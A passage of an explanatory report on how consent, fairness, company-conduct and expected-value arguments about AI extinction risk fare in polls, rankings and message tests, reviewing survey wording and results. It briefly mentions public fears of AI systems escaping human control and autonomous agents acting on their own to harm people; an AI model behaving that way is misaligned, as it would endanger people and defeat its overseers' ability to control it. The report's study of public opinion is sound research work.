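# How consent, fairness and expected-value arguments about AI extinction risk perform in polls and message tests

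## The arguments being compared and how messages are tested

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems could kill everyone on Earth, because people lose control of them or because someone turns them into weapons. For years, mostly researchers and philosophers discussed it. It reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate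 breaks containment* (2026).

Campaigners who want governments to act on such warnings have to give the public a reason to care, and one warning can support several reasons. A message's *frame* is the reason or emphasis it gives for caring about a fact, as distinct from the fact itself. Researchers have used polls, ranking exercises, focus groups and randomised experiments to find out which messages work. Readers need to know which argument the participants heard and which reaction the researchers recorded to interpret the results.

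### Four frames

A *consent frame* is a message that AI developers expose people to a danger those people never agreed to. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) uses a taxi ride as an example. A driver sees a drawbridge starting to rise and asks the family in the back seat whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family declines. Häggström contrasts the driver, who asked, with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives a new model might put at risk. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a similar complaint about governments. In *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, Bove (2026) quotes him calling it a dereliction of duty to let private companies "play Russian roulette with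 every human being on earth".

Häggström admits that consent is harder to define than the taxi example suggests. In medicine, informed consent means that each patient can refuse. If each of eight billion people could refuse, no large project would ever go ahead, but under any weaker rule some people would face the danger without having agreed to it. Häggström therefore asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is at the centre of the campaign and voters understand it. So the consent argument has a personal version (nobody asked you) and a political one (nobody voted for this). Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* centres on the political version, accusing AI companies of building the technology "without the permission or consent of the people". The two versions could easily perform differently in a test, since the political one includes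 a remedy.

A *fairness frame* is a message that a few people gain from the risk while everyone bears it. *The perpetual technological cage* argues that without a global consensus on superintelligence, "the risks will be shared by all, but the upside won't". Fairness and consent are separate complaints, because a public could vote for a gamble whose winnings all go to shareholders, and a company could promise to split its profits equally among everyone alive without asking for their consent. Speakers often make both complaints together. When proposing a ban on superintelligence, Senator Bernie Sanders said the future of humanity "cannot be left in the hands of a handful of ..." (Walker, 2026, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*), which is partly a complaint about who decides and partly one about who is rich.

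A speaker using a *company-conduct frame* argues that AI companies act recklessly or can't be trusted to police themselves. The best-known recent example is Coxon's charge that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". The self-policing argument appeared later the same month in publicity for Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's bill to ban superintelligence: "we cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules" (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, 2026).

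An *expected-value frame* multiplies the probability of extinction by the size of the loss, sometimes counting future generations. Häggström calculates that if releasing a model carried a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths. If the loss also included future generations, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10^16 future humans, the expected toll would be 10 billion. Häggström takes the first figure seriously but declines to base the case on either. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss follows the same reasoning as Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slim chance of infinite reward makes belief in God a good bet. Decision theorists still disagree about when this reasoning is valid.

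Few real messages keep to a single frame. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) quotes more of Coxon's thread, including the objection that the endgame of AI development "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". That is a consent argument within an attack on company conduct. Other campaign texts use none of the four frames. In the petition in *Sign our open statement*, the campaign group ControlAI appeals to authority, arguing that governments should pass binding rules because Nobel laureates, leading scientists and the companies' own chief executives have warned of extinction. ControlAI counts more than 200,000 supporters for the petition, but nobody can tell from that total how many a consent or fairness text would have collected.

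### The same facts in four messages

To compare frames, a researcher has to give every participant the same facts and change only the reason for caring. Suppose all participants first read that a company is building a superintelligent system with a 5% chance of killing everyone, that the company has not put the decision to a public vote, that its owners will keep most of the profits, and that no outside body has the power to stop the work.

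The 5% is a stipulation, though people who follow the subject will recognise it. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *The story of AI might be this* cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,000 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5%. After the background, each participant reads one of these messages:

| Frame | Message | What the listener has to accept |
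|---|---|---|
| Expected value | A 5% chance of losing 8 billion people is as bad as 400 million deaths. Count the generations who would never live, and it is far worse. | A possible loss matters in proportion to its probability, and future people count |
| Consent | This company is taking a 5% chance with your life and your family's lives. It never asked you. | Nobody may impose a risk this large on people without their agreement |
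| Fairness | If the 5% chance comes up, everyone dies. If it doesn't, the owners keep the profits. | Those who carry a risk should share in the gain |
| Company conduct | This company knows about the 5% chance and is pressing ahead anyway. Don't trust it to police itself. | A responsible company would stop, or would let outsiders stop it |

The first message multiplies a 5% chance of extinction by 8 billion people to get 400 million expected deaths. This is the average of two possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. There is a 95% chance that nobody dies and a 5% chance that everybody does. Replacing the present population with Bostrom's 10^16 future people gives 500 trillion expected lives lost, more than a million times as many. A listener who thinks that people who do not yet exist cannot lose anything will reject the second number but may still accept the first.

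An expected-value argument can also support building the system if the benefits are large enough. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström cites, would not halt AI development for an extinction risk below 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. This reply is weaker against the consent argument, since a taxi driver who offers to save an hour instead of five minutes still has to ask the passenger. The size of the risk still matters, however. Häggström would not object to a manoeuvre with a 10^-30 chance of a fatal crash, even if the driver did not ask.

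Even in this simple example, the messages differ in more than their frames. Only the expected-value text contains a second large number, and only the consent text mentions the listener's family, so either detail could explain a difference in results. The writer also has to specify what the 5% covers. Häggström warns that a risk people tolerate for one release recurs with the next, and at 5% per release, extinction would be more likely than not by the fourteenth release.

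The background on its own would not be a neutral starting point either. Axios observed of the September 2026 uproar that people inside an AI laboratory can use a 10% estimate as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear a safety alarm, as they would if Boeing's head of safety gave those odds for its next generation of aircraft. Some participants will already see the issue as one of company conduct before they read further. Psychologists have long found that people accept involuntary risks less readily than risks they choose, which gives advocates a reason to expect the consent message to do well.

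### The 2022 dispute over longtermist pitches

Advocates in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to wherever they will do the most good, had already argued at length about which reasons to give. They disagreed over longtermism, which the philosopher William MacAskill defines as the view that people should do much more to protect the interests of future generations. Introductions to the movement often presented longtermism first and AI afterwards.

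In *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”*, the AI safety researcher Nanda (2022) thought the philosophy was a distraction and two claims were enough: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within Nanda's lifetime, and that engineered or natural pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance. These claims are strange to a newcomer, and each extra premise makes it easier to lose the listener. Nanda also thought the listener didn't need to accept the formal theory of expected value, because people who have never heard of it still want bridges and planes to be far safer than one failure in a thousand.

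Two months later the writer Scott Alexander made the same case more bluntly. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, Alexander (2022) wrote that if you are under about 50, AI might kill you and everyone you know. Starting there keeps the argument on whether the danger is real rather than on what anyone owes to people in the year 30,000. Alexander did look for a case where counting future people changes the decision, and described a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill all 10 billion people alive. If poverty is one-tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, so someone who counts only the living should be indifferent. A longtermist would choose the chance to prevent the war. Alexander argued that choices this neat almost never come up. The journalist Matthew Yglesias made a similar argument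 in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, that reducing such risks seems important without any grand philosophy.

MacAskill's reply under Alexander's post relied partly on message tests by the research group Rethink Priorities. None of the messages was about AI. The educated public had reacted about equally well to longtermism and to existential risk, and one of the three best-performing messages was about securing a good future for "the children of their children". When the researchers asked which threats governments should prepare for, AI came last of about ten, though MacAskill gave this little emphasis. Another commenter pointed out that the other two top messages were mainly about risk. That seems right, and it makes the results closer to a tie than to a win for longtermism.

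MacAskill also worried that people who join only because they fear for their own lives might later decide that the risk is small compared with the benefits AI could bring them, and start pushing for faster development.

The sharper objection was that "You might die" is a strong pitch if the risk is 10% but a weak one if it is 0.1%, whereas a longtermist can treat even a one-in-a-thousand risk as the most important problem in the world. Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, argued that without some concern for future people, extinction risks might not come out ahead of other good causes. A commenter on the post estimated that a person would probably have to value future generations at roughly 10 to 100 times the present one, because spending on extinction risks has diminishing returns. The first billion dollars might be a bargain, but after tens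 of billions, a donor who cares only about people alive today could reasonably prefer malaria nets.

Lifland's objection is a good one for donors, who have to rank causes against each other, but it is much weaker for voters. A voter can want AI companies regulated because the danger justifies a law, without believing that extinction outranks malaria. By 2025 Häggström, who has some sympathy for longtermism, was calling it "an impractical detour" in this context, because by 2030 AI might kill people who are alive now.

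The people debating in 2022 also had few arguments to choose from. Alexander's and MacAskill's pitches both describe a danger without blaming anyone for it, while consent, fairness and company-conduct messages all identify someone to blame. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and paddo concluded that the two had never differed about the danger, only about who should be in control. An advocate who accepts paddo's conclusion has little use for another estimate of how many people might die.

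Naming a culprit has its own drawback, because the complaint that nobody asked the public also applies to nearly everything else people dislike about AI, including job losses and data centres. In the discussion of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, an organiser of the protest group PauseAI guessed that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks and grievances. PauseAI still keeps extinction as its core message to politicians and journalists, and the organiser regards drifting into a general anti-AI campaign as a real danger.

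### Four outcomes and four ways to measure them

Researchers can judge a message by its effect on at least four things. *Belief in the risk* is whether a person thinks AI could cause extinction, and how likely they think it is. *Concern* is how much the prospect worries them. *Policy support* is whether they favour a measure such as a pause or a ban. *Mobilisation* is whether they act, for example by signing a petition, contacting a representative or joining a group. Polls can also measure *salience*, which is how important people consider the issue compared with others. Somebody can be very worried about AI when a pollster brings it up and still vote based on grocery prices.

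One of these outcomes can change without the others. Nanda noted that a person can accept the arguments for AI risk intellectually without feeling able to act on them. Someone who thinks extinction is science fiction may also back a ban on superintelligence out of dislike for the companies, so a message about company conduct could raise policy support without changing belief. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, posted a research proposal on Manifund, a site for funding projects, about what it called a "mobilization gap", in which majorities tell pollsters that they are concerned about AI and want stronger regulation, yet few join a campaign. Online reach does not measure any of the four outcomes. Coxon's first post had 169 million views within a week, but viewers may have agreed with it, ridiculed it or scrolled past.

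A *poll level* is the share of people who give an answer at one moment, such as the 80% who agree that companies should not risk everyone's lives without asking. It shows where the public stands, but it cannot show that the argument persuaded anyone, since the 80% may have thought so for years.

In a *ranking*, people compare messages with each other, usually with a technique called *MaxDiff*. Participants see a few messages at a time, pick the most and least compelling, and repeat this with new sets until the researcher can place every message on one scale. Because they have to choose, participants can't call everything "very convincing". But the scale is relative, so the top message could still be poor if the others were worse. A ranking also measures how compelling people find a message, not whether it changes their minds.

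Researchers use focus groups to measure live reactions. In a *dial test*, participants turn a dial up or down while they listen to a script, and researchers match the dial readings to the words. This can locate the exact phrase at which the group turns hostile, which a poll can't do. But the groups are usually small, and a favorable reaction during the script may fade within hours.

A *treatment effect* is the average difference in an outcome between people randomly assigned to see a message and people assigned to a comparison group. Suppose 73% of people who read the consent message support a pause on AI development, compared with 70% of the comparison group. The effect is 3 percentage points, and because assignment was random, the message is the likely cause if the groups are large enough to rule out luck. Social Change Lab planned for about 1,600 participants and eight conditions, which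 gives at most about 200 people per condition, and fewer if the 1,600 were split across countries. With two groups of 200 and support near 70%, the margin of error on the difference is about 9 points either way, so a true effect of 3 points would usually go undetected.

Randomisation does not remove *demand effects*, which occur when participants change their answers because they guess what the researcher wants. Someone who has just read four sentences about reckless companies can tell which answer that is. Asking people to sign a real petition helps, since signing takes slightly more commitment than ticking a box.

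A frame can do well by one method and badly by another because people already agree with it. If nearly everyone already believes that companies should ask people before risking their lives, a consent message will get very high support in a poll and may well win a ranking, but it will change almost nobody's views in an experiment.

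## Polls on extinction risk, company conduct and who should decide

Polls can measure how much of an argument the public already accepts before anyone tests it as a message. Pollsters have asked Americans many questions about AI and human extinction since 2023, and the share who seem worried ranges from about a quarter to about three-quarters, depending mainly on the question.

### Belief in extinction risk

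In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and AI executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, had drafted the statement. The following month Rethink Priorities, the group whose message tests MacAskill cited in 2022, asked a sample of Americans about it, and 59% agreed while 26% disagreed.

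The statement claims that AI could cause extinction and that preventing this should be among the world's top priorities, and people can reject either claim. Rethink Priorities sorted objectors' written explanations into themes and found more resistance to the second claim. About 36% of those who disagreed thought other problems mattered more, often naming climate change, while about 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Others thought AI wasn't a threat yet, or expected people to keep it under control. Among the whole public, about 9% objected because something else was more important, and about 6% because they didn't believe AI would cause extinction.

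An expected-value message at least gives the larger group a reason to put AI before climate change, because it compares problems by the size of the possible loss. A consent message doesn't, but it may not need to, since someone can think climate change is the bigger problem and still resent an AI company for risking their life.

By the autumn of 2026, after Coxon's resignation, pollsters were asking about extinction more directly. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Only 11% were not concerned at all. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

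Politico's pollsters asked people to rate the risk on a scale. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% of 2,064 adults chose "almost certain", 20% a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. The 17% figure is hard to take at face value because Landymore describes this group as almost certain that AI *could* wipe everyone out, which is a much weaker belief than being almost certain that it will.

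The lowest figure comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran from 29 May to 3 June. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.

Some of the gap between 27% and 73% may reflect a real change in opinion, since The Argument's poll came three months before Coxon resigned. But the questions differ enough that they would produce a large gap even if nobody had changed their mind. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can truthfully say they are very concerned about human survival, call the risk moderate, and deny that extinction is likely. Each answer alone would give a different impression of what that person believes.

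This makes the 27% a poor guide to how people would respond to an expected-value argument. The argument is meant to persuade people who think extinction is unlikely, because an unlikely loss can still be worth preventing. A better test would ask respondents for a probability and then ask what they would give up to reduce it, although the answer format can change the probability they state.

People who fear for human survival don't all have the same disaster in mind. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing so. Extinction risk covers both, but campaigners mostly talk about the second, which is the greater worry for only a third of respondents.

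### How much people think about it

People who express concern about extinction risk from AI when a pollster raises it may not be concerned the rest of the time. In a British survey by Rethink Priorities, only 9% of respondents named AI when answering an open-ended question about what might cause human extinction.

For Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), 1,087 Americans answered open-ended questions about AI by speaking into a microphone in March and April 2026. The largest group, 33%, were concerned but had mixed feelings. The most common worries were lack of regulation, job losses and misinformation. Only a few people remarked on their own that even the builders of AI don't seem to feel in control of it, which is most of a company-conduct argument.

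In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. More than nine in ten of the people who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two, and they made up 25% of all voters.

Jain's title calls this not caring, which seems too strong. The question as reported sets no date for the extinction, and someone who expects it in two centuries could sensibly worry more about rent. If 27% of voters thought extinction likely and 25% thought so but didn't prioritise AI, only about 2% thought so and put AI in their top two. The other 4% who put AI in their top two must have had different reasons. That fits the PauseAI organiser's guess that about half of the group's recruits care much less about extinction than about other grievances.

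Jain compares the situation with abortion. Polls had long shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but they didn't show how badly Republicans would suffer until the Supreme Court did it. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that for AI the equivalent event would be a crisis. If he is right, events may affect salience more than arguments of any kind do, and a message test run in a calm month could understate the effect the same message would have during a crisis.

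### Trends since 2023

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives one of the few comparisons of opinion on extinction risk over time. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried that AI might end humanity. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was nearly unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

General worry and anger about AI have risen too. In a December 2025 poll, Fox News found 63% of voters extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Democrats used to trust AI more than Republicans did. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans.

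But at least one attitude barely changed after the uproar of September 2026. Quinnipiac University pollsters asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives. The answers were nearly the same, with 53% expecting more harm in September. Coxon's warning was about everyone dying, so perhaps it had little to do with daily life. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who expects a viral message to shift opinion about AI in general.

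Trends in fear of *losing control* are much harder to read, because pollsters use the phrase to mean different things. A large majority of voters agree that there is a serious risk of losing control of powerful AI. In a September 2026 survey for the communications firm Bryson Gillette, 61% expected humans to keep little or no control over superintelligent AI if it were built. Quinnipiac's 33% fear autonomous agents more than human misuse. In July, 48% told the polling firm Verasight that they worried that AI would make them lose control over decisions that affect their own lives.

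Grouping these results under "loss of control" could make concern appear to rise from 48% in July to 61% in September, or to fall from 48% to 33% over the same months. Neither would be a trend, because the questions differ. The 48% figure measures worry about daily life, the 61% measures a prediction about a future system, and the 33% comes from a question that made people choose between two fears, even if they were terrified of both. Only a series that repeats one question with the same answer options can show which way opinion moved. The repeated questions above show either a rise or no change, but none of them is about losing control.

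The split between the parties also depends on what the pollster asks. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Respondents came from a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling. Overall, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The parties gave similar answers on whether keeping AI under human control should be a government priority.

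President Trump has opposed slowing AI down, which may be why speed divides people more than control does. Ending a message with a demand to slow down therefore brings in a partisan dispute that a message about control can avoid, whatever moral reason the message gives first.

### Distrust of the companies

Of the arguments in the previous section, the one about company conduct starts with the most agreement. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 45% of adults have no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, another 29% do not have much, and 3% have a lot. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) asked 2,257 likely voters a narrower question, whether they trusted the companies to prioritise safety adequately, and found that 70% distrusted them and 12% trusted them. Majorities of both Democrats (78%) and Republicans (58%) distrusted them.

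British opinion looks similar. In a poll that ControlAI commissioned in January 2025, only 9% of respondents trusted technology chief executives to act in the public interest when discussing AI regulation.

A survey by the Seismic Foundation, which has also ranked campaign messages, found that 42% of people think AI developers don't have the public's interests and safety in mind. This is lower than the 70% and 74% but doesn't contradict them, because people can have little trust in a company without having a firm opinion about its motives. The lower number is probably more relevant to campaigners, because a company-conduct message accuses the companies of something.

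The message "They know it could kill us and they are pressing ahead anyway" also depends on people believing that the companies mean their own warnings. In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought they were marketing their products, according to The Express Tribune. People in the second group already distrust the companies, and for that reason don't believe in the danger. Making them more suspicious could backfire on an advocate who wants them to take extinction seriously.

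### Who gains

Poll questions match the fairness argument less closely. In a July 2025 survey of 1,000 registered voters for the Napolitan News Service (2025), 59% thought AI gives more power to the companies that create it than to the people who use it. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 43% of adults think industry-drafted regulations mainly benefit the companies, and 9% think they mainly protect the public.

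These answers suggest that people suspect the deal is one-sided, but neither question mentions extinction or any other danger. A person could believe that AI companies have too much power over their users, as people say of supermarkets and banks, without having thought about who bears the risk of a catastrophe.

The public seems to connect AI with unequal gains most readily when it comes to jobs. In the AP-NORC survey, about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to protect American workers, roughly the same share as for keeping AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a Minnesota truck driver who pictures a train of self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. A fairness message about extinction would have to compete with worry about jobs or draw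 on it. If it drew on it, nobody could be sure whether people were responding to the risk of extinction or the threat to jobs.

### Who should decide

For the consent argument, advocates are most likely to cite a question from the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. In the survey, 82% agreed that AI companies should not build systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over them, and 8% disagreed. The institute is a polling group that argues for AI regulation, and it recruited its sample through opt-in web panels.

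The condition in that sentence is control, though, so a company that proved it could control its system would be free to build it without anyone's permission. Someone could agree because the public never consented, because companies are reckless, or because the expected loss is too large. They could also agree without any moral theory, since building a machine you can't control sounds like a bad idea. An 82% result is encouraging for all four frames but doesn't favour any of them.

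Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, gives more detail on the Bryson Gillette survey of 1,000 registered voters. The survey defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion, and 58% opposed companies building it. The word "companies" could matter a great deal, because some of the 58% may object to a private firm making the decision, which is close to the consent argument, while others may object to anyone building it. Randomly swapping "companies" for "the government" or "an international project" would separate the two objections at very little cost.

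Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes interviews the same firm had conducted a year earlier with 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence. The institute's headline was that 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be built, which again makes safety the condition. In Britain, 60% in ControlAI's poll backed outlawing the development of smarter-than-human AI. That goes further, but the question was still about what to do, not who has the right to choose.

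None of the 35 questions in the AI Policy Institute's survey covers what chance of catastrophe people would accept, or whether companies need the public's permission to take such a risk. Häggström's taxi passengers answered both questions when the driver told them the odds and the benefit and asked for their permission.

A survey could do the same by telling people that a new system has a 1% chance of killing everyone and a stated benefit, asking whether the company should be allowed to release it, and varying the percentage between respondents. If most people refused at 5% and accepted at 0.01%, they would be reasoning roughly in expected values. If many refused at every percentage unless there had been a vote, that would be evidence that consent matters to them separately from expected value.

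The poll question closest to asking about absolute moral limits comes from the University of Wisconsin's *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), in which 49.5% disagreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of its benefits. About half the public therefore rejects a flat prohibition, but this is weak evidence of their views on consent, since most people who object to an imposed risk would presumably drop the objection if they were asked and agreed.

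Consent to using AI is a separate question. The 48% who worry about losing control over decisions in their own lives are probably thinking about AI used by employers, insurers and schools, which people can sometimes refuse or at least complain about. The Rutgers survey found almost no opposition to everyday disclosure rules, such as making schools tell people when AI evaluates students. It also found that 48% of people who use AI daily are worried about it.

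People who use a chatbot every day haven't thereby agreed to an extinction risk from a later, more powerful product, and closing their accounts wouldn't protect them from it. So neither heavy use of chatbots nor reluctance to use them is good evidence of how people would respond to the consent argument about extinction risk.

Another problem for the political version of the consent argument, that nobody voted for this, is that people don't much trust the politicians they vote for. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party. An earlier Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), from March, found that 74% thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year before. People seem to want the government to regulate AI more, but don't seem to expect it to do so well.

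The preference for government over industry varies between polls. The AI Policy Institute found 62% in favour of government-led safety standards and 24% in favour of company-led ones. Six months earlier, Fox News found voters much more divided about who should steer AI. Men and people over 65 preferred Congress, while women and younger voters leaned towards the tech industry monitoring its own products.

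That seems odd, because women in the AI Policy Institute's survey were more worried about AI than men (65% against 47%). Perhaps people can worry about a technology without wanting Congress to run it. A consent message that ends with "so let Congress decide" could lose the support of some of the people it frightened.

### Agreement, forced choices and the eight oversight questions

Survey researchers often worry that items like the 82% one are subject to *agreement bias*, the tendency of some respondents to agree with almost any statement out of politeness, haste or lack of an opinion. Suppose 20% of a sample agree with everything and the other 80% are evenly divided. Then 60% will agree that companies should halt a project, and 60% of a matching sample will agree that they should carry on. A *forced choice* avoids this by making people pick between the two positions, so there is no single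 statement to agree with. If the habitual agreers then split evenly, the result is 50–50, which matches the views of the other respondents.

The AI Policy Institute's survey used both formats. According to the institute's report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the survey measured policy preferences mainly by setting each option against its strongest objection. Three statements about control were agree-or-disagree items with no objection attached, and they got the highest support in the survey: 86% for a guaranteed off switch, 84% for Congress addressing the risk of losing control, and the 82% above.

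The second item also combines two claims, that the risk is serious and that Congress should act on it, so a respondent who accepts only one has no accurate way to answer. All three items also followed two questions that mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks.

Agreement bias can't explain numbers this large, however. Subtracting 20 points from the 82% who agree still leaves 62%, compared with 8% who disagree. The Quinnipiac University Poll also found 86% support for making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", so most people support the idea even when the question mentions a drawback.

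The institute reports that support for government oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions, and presents this as showing that the result holds when the wording changes. The full list of questions makes that interpretation doubtful.

| What counted as oversight | What the question set against it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety and security measures | No regulation | 78% |
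| A law requiring safety tests before release | Arguments for and against | 71% |
| Active government review of advanced models | Helping companies develop AI quickly | 69% |
| Formal safety review, similar to that for new drugs | Light-touch oversight | 68% |
| Required government review | Voluntary review | 65% |
| A formal review process by executive order | Arguments for and against | 65% |
| Government-led safety standards | Company-led standards | 62% |
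| National-security testing that companies work on with the government | Arguments for and against | 59% |

A law requiring tests is stricter than a testing programme that companies have agreed to join, and some people will have good reasons to support only one of them. The alternatives also differ in strength. "No regulation", which would put all responsibility for illegal use on users, attracted only 8%, so it was an easy option to beat.

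The report says that the AI Policy Institute used split samples for several topics, showing random halves of the sample different framings, and that this produced the 59% to 78% range. The published questionnaire doesn't support this. When only some respondents got a question, the institute printed the smaller number underneath, such as 823 for the question on how people had voted. None of the eight oversight questions has such a note. As far as the published figures show, the whole sample answered all eight in one sitting, and no two ask the same thing in different words.

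The best comparison in the list is between the two questions about a formal review before release. After reading arguments from both sides, 65% of respondents supported formal review. When they had to choose between formal review and light-touch oversight, 68% chose formal review. The small difference suggests that format matters little once respondents have heard the other side. But the second question also mentioned new drugs, and respondents may have tried to be consistent with their answer to the first.

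### Support for stopping depends on the alternative

Changing the alternative has a much bigger effect. The AI Policy Institute asked twice, in almost the same words, about a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, to last until research proved such systems safe. The ban won by 63% to 17% when the alternative was no regulation, but lost by 66% to 21% when the alternative was mandatory safety measures. The effect was smaller in questions about local data centres, where support for keeping them out fell from 57% to 38% once regulated data centres were an option.

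Other pollsters' results fall between the two readings for the AI ban:

| Poll | Alternative to stopping | Chose to stop |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No regulation | 63% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Carrying on, for the benefits | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Three other options, including slowing down | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety measures | 21% |

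The samples and wording also vary, so the differences between pollsters' results are only approximate. Still, the pattern fits a public that mostly wants some action and will accept a moderate measure when one is offered. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% chose slowing down, well ahead of stopping, and CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The AI Policy Institute itself interprets support for a ban more as a rejection of the unregulated alternative than as a call for prohibition, which seems right.

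An advocate for a pause can accurately quote the 63%, and an opponent can accurately quote the 21%. In a message test, the policy question at the end can matter more than the message before it. Two researchers testing the same consent message could find very different levels of support for a pause if one offered no regulation as the alternative and the other offered mandatory standards. Messages could still be compared fairly within each study, but not between the two.

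### Why agreement isn't persuasion

People may agree with a statement because they already believed it or because agreeing has no consequences for them. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that the statement would change their minds about anything else.

In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI before demonstrating control, and 21% chose a temporary ban over mandatory safety measures. At least 61% of the whole sample therefore agreed with the statement but did not choose the ban. They weren't necessarily being inconsistent, since the safety measures option also promised to stop AI from evading human control. But a campaigner who took the 82% as support for a ban would be wrong about most of the people who agreed.

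The Politico poll shows a similar gap between seeing a risk and supporting a pause. In that poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity and 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% saw such a risk but didn't choose a pause. Among Trump voters the shares were 60% and 44%. Persuading more people that the risk is real would not necessarily lead them to support a pause. Some may have weighed the benefits, or the competition with China, and decided to accept the danger.

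A message could also add little support for the control statement, since only 18% of voters had not already agreed with it. Opinion has far more room to move on other questions. Before September 2026, 94% of voters did not have AI among their top two issues and 73% did not call extinction likely. Even in the later Politico poll, 52% did not choose a pause.

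## Ranking exercises and focus groups run for campaigners

Poll respondents can agree with every statement they see, which is little help to a campaigner who has time for only one argument. Between October 2025 and August 2026, several organisations ran tests in which people compared AI messages, rated AI worries side by side, or reacted to a script as they listened. All of these tests ended before Coxon resigned in September 2026.

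### How the Seismic ranking worked

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest ranking exercise. The two lead authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. Their co-authors came from Blue State, a digital campaigning agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The paper lists no outside funder.

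The team wanted to know which messages would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 people answered 15 MaxDiff questions each, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. The team recruited respondents from five online panels and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

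Respondents therefore saw messages 63,780 times (1,063 × 15 × 4), or about 3,540 times per message. A typical person saw each message about three times, usually alongside different messages.

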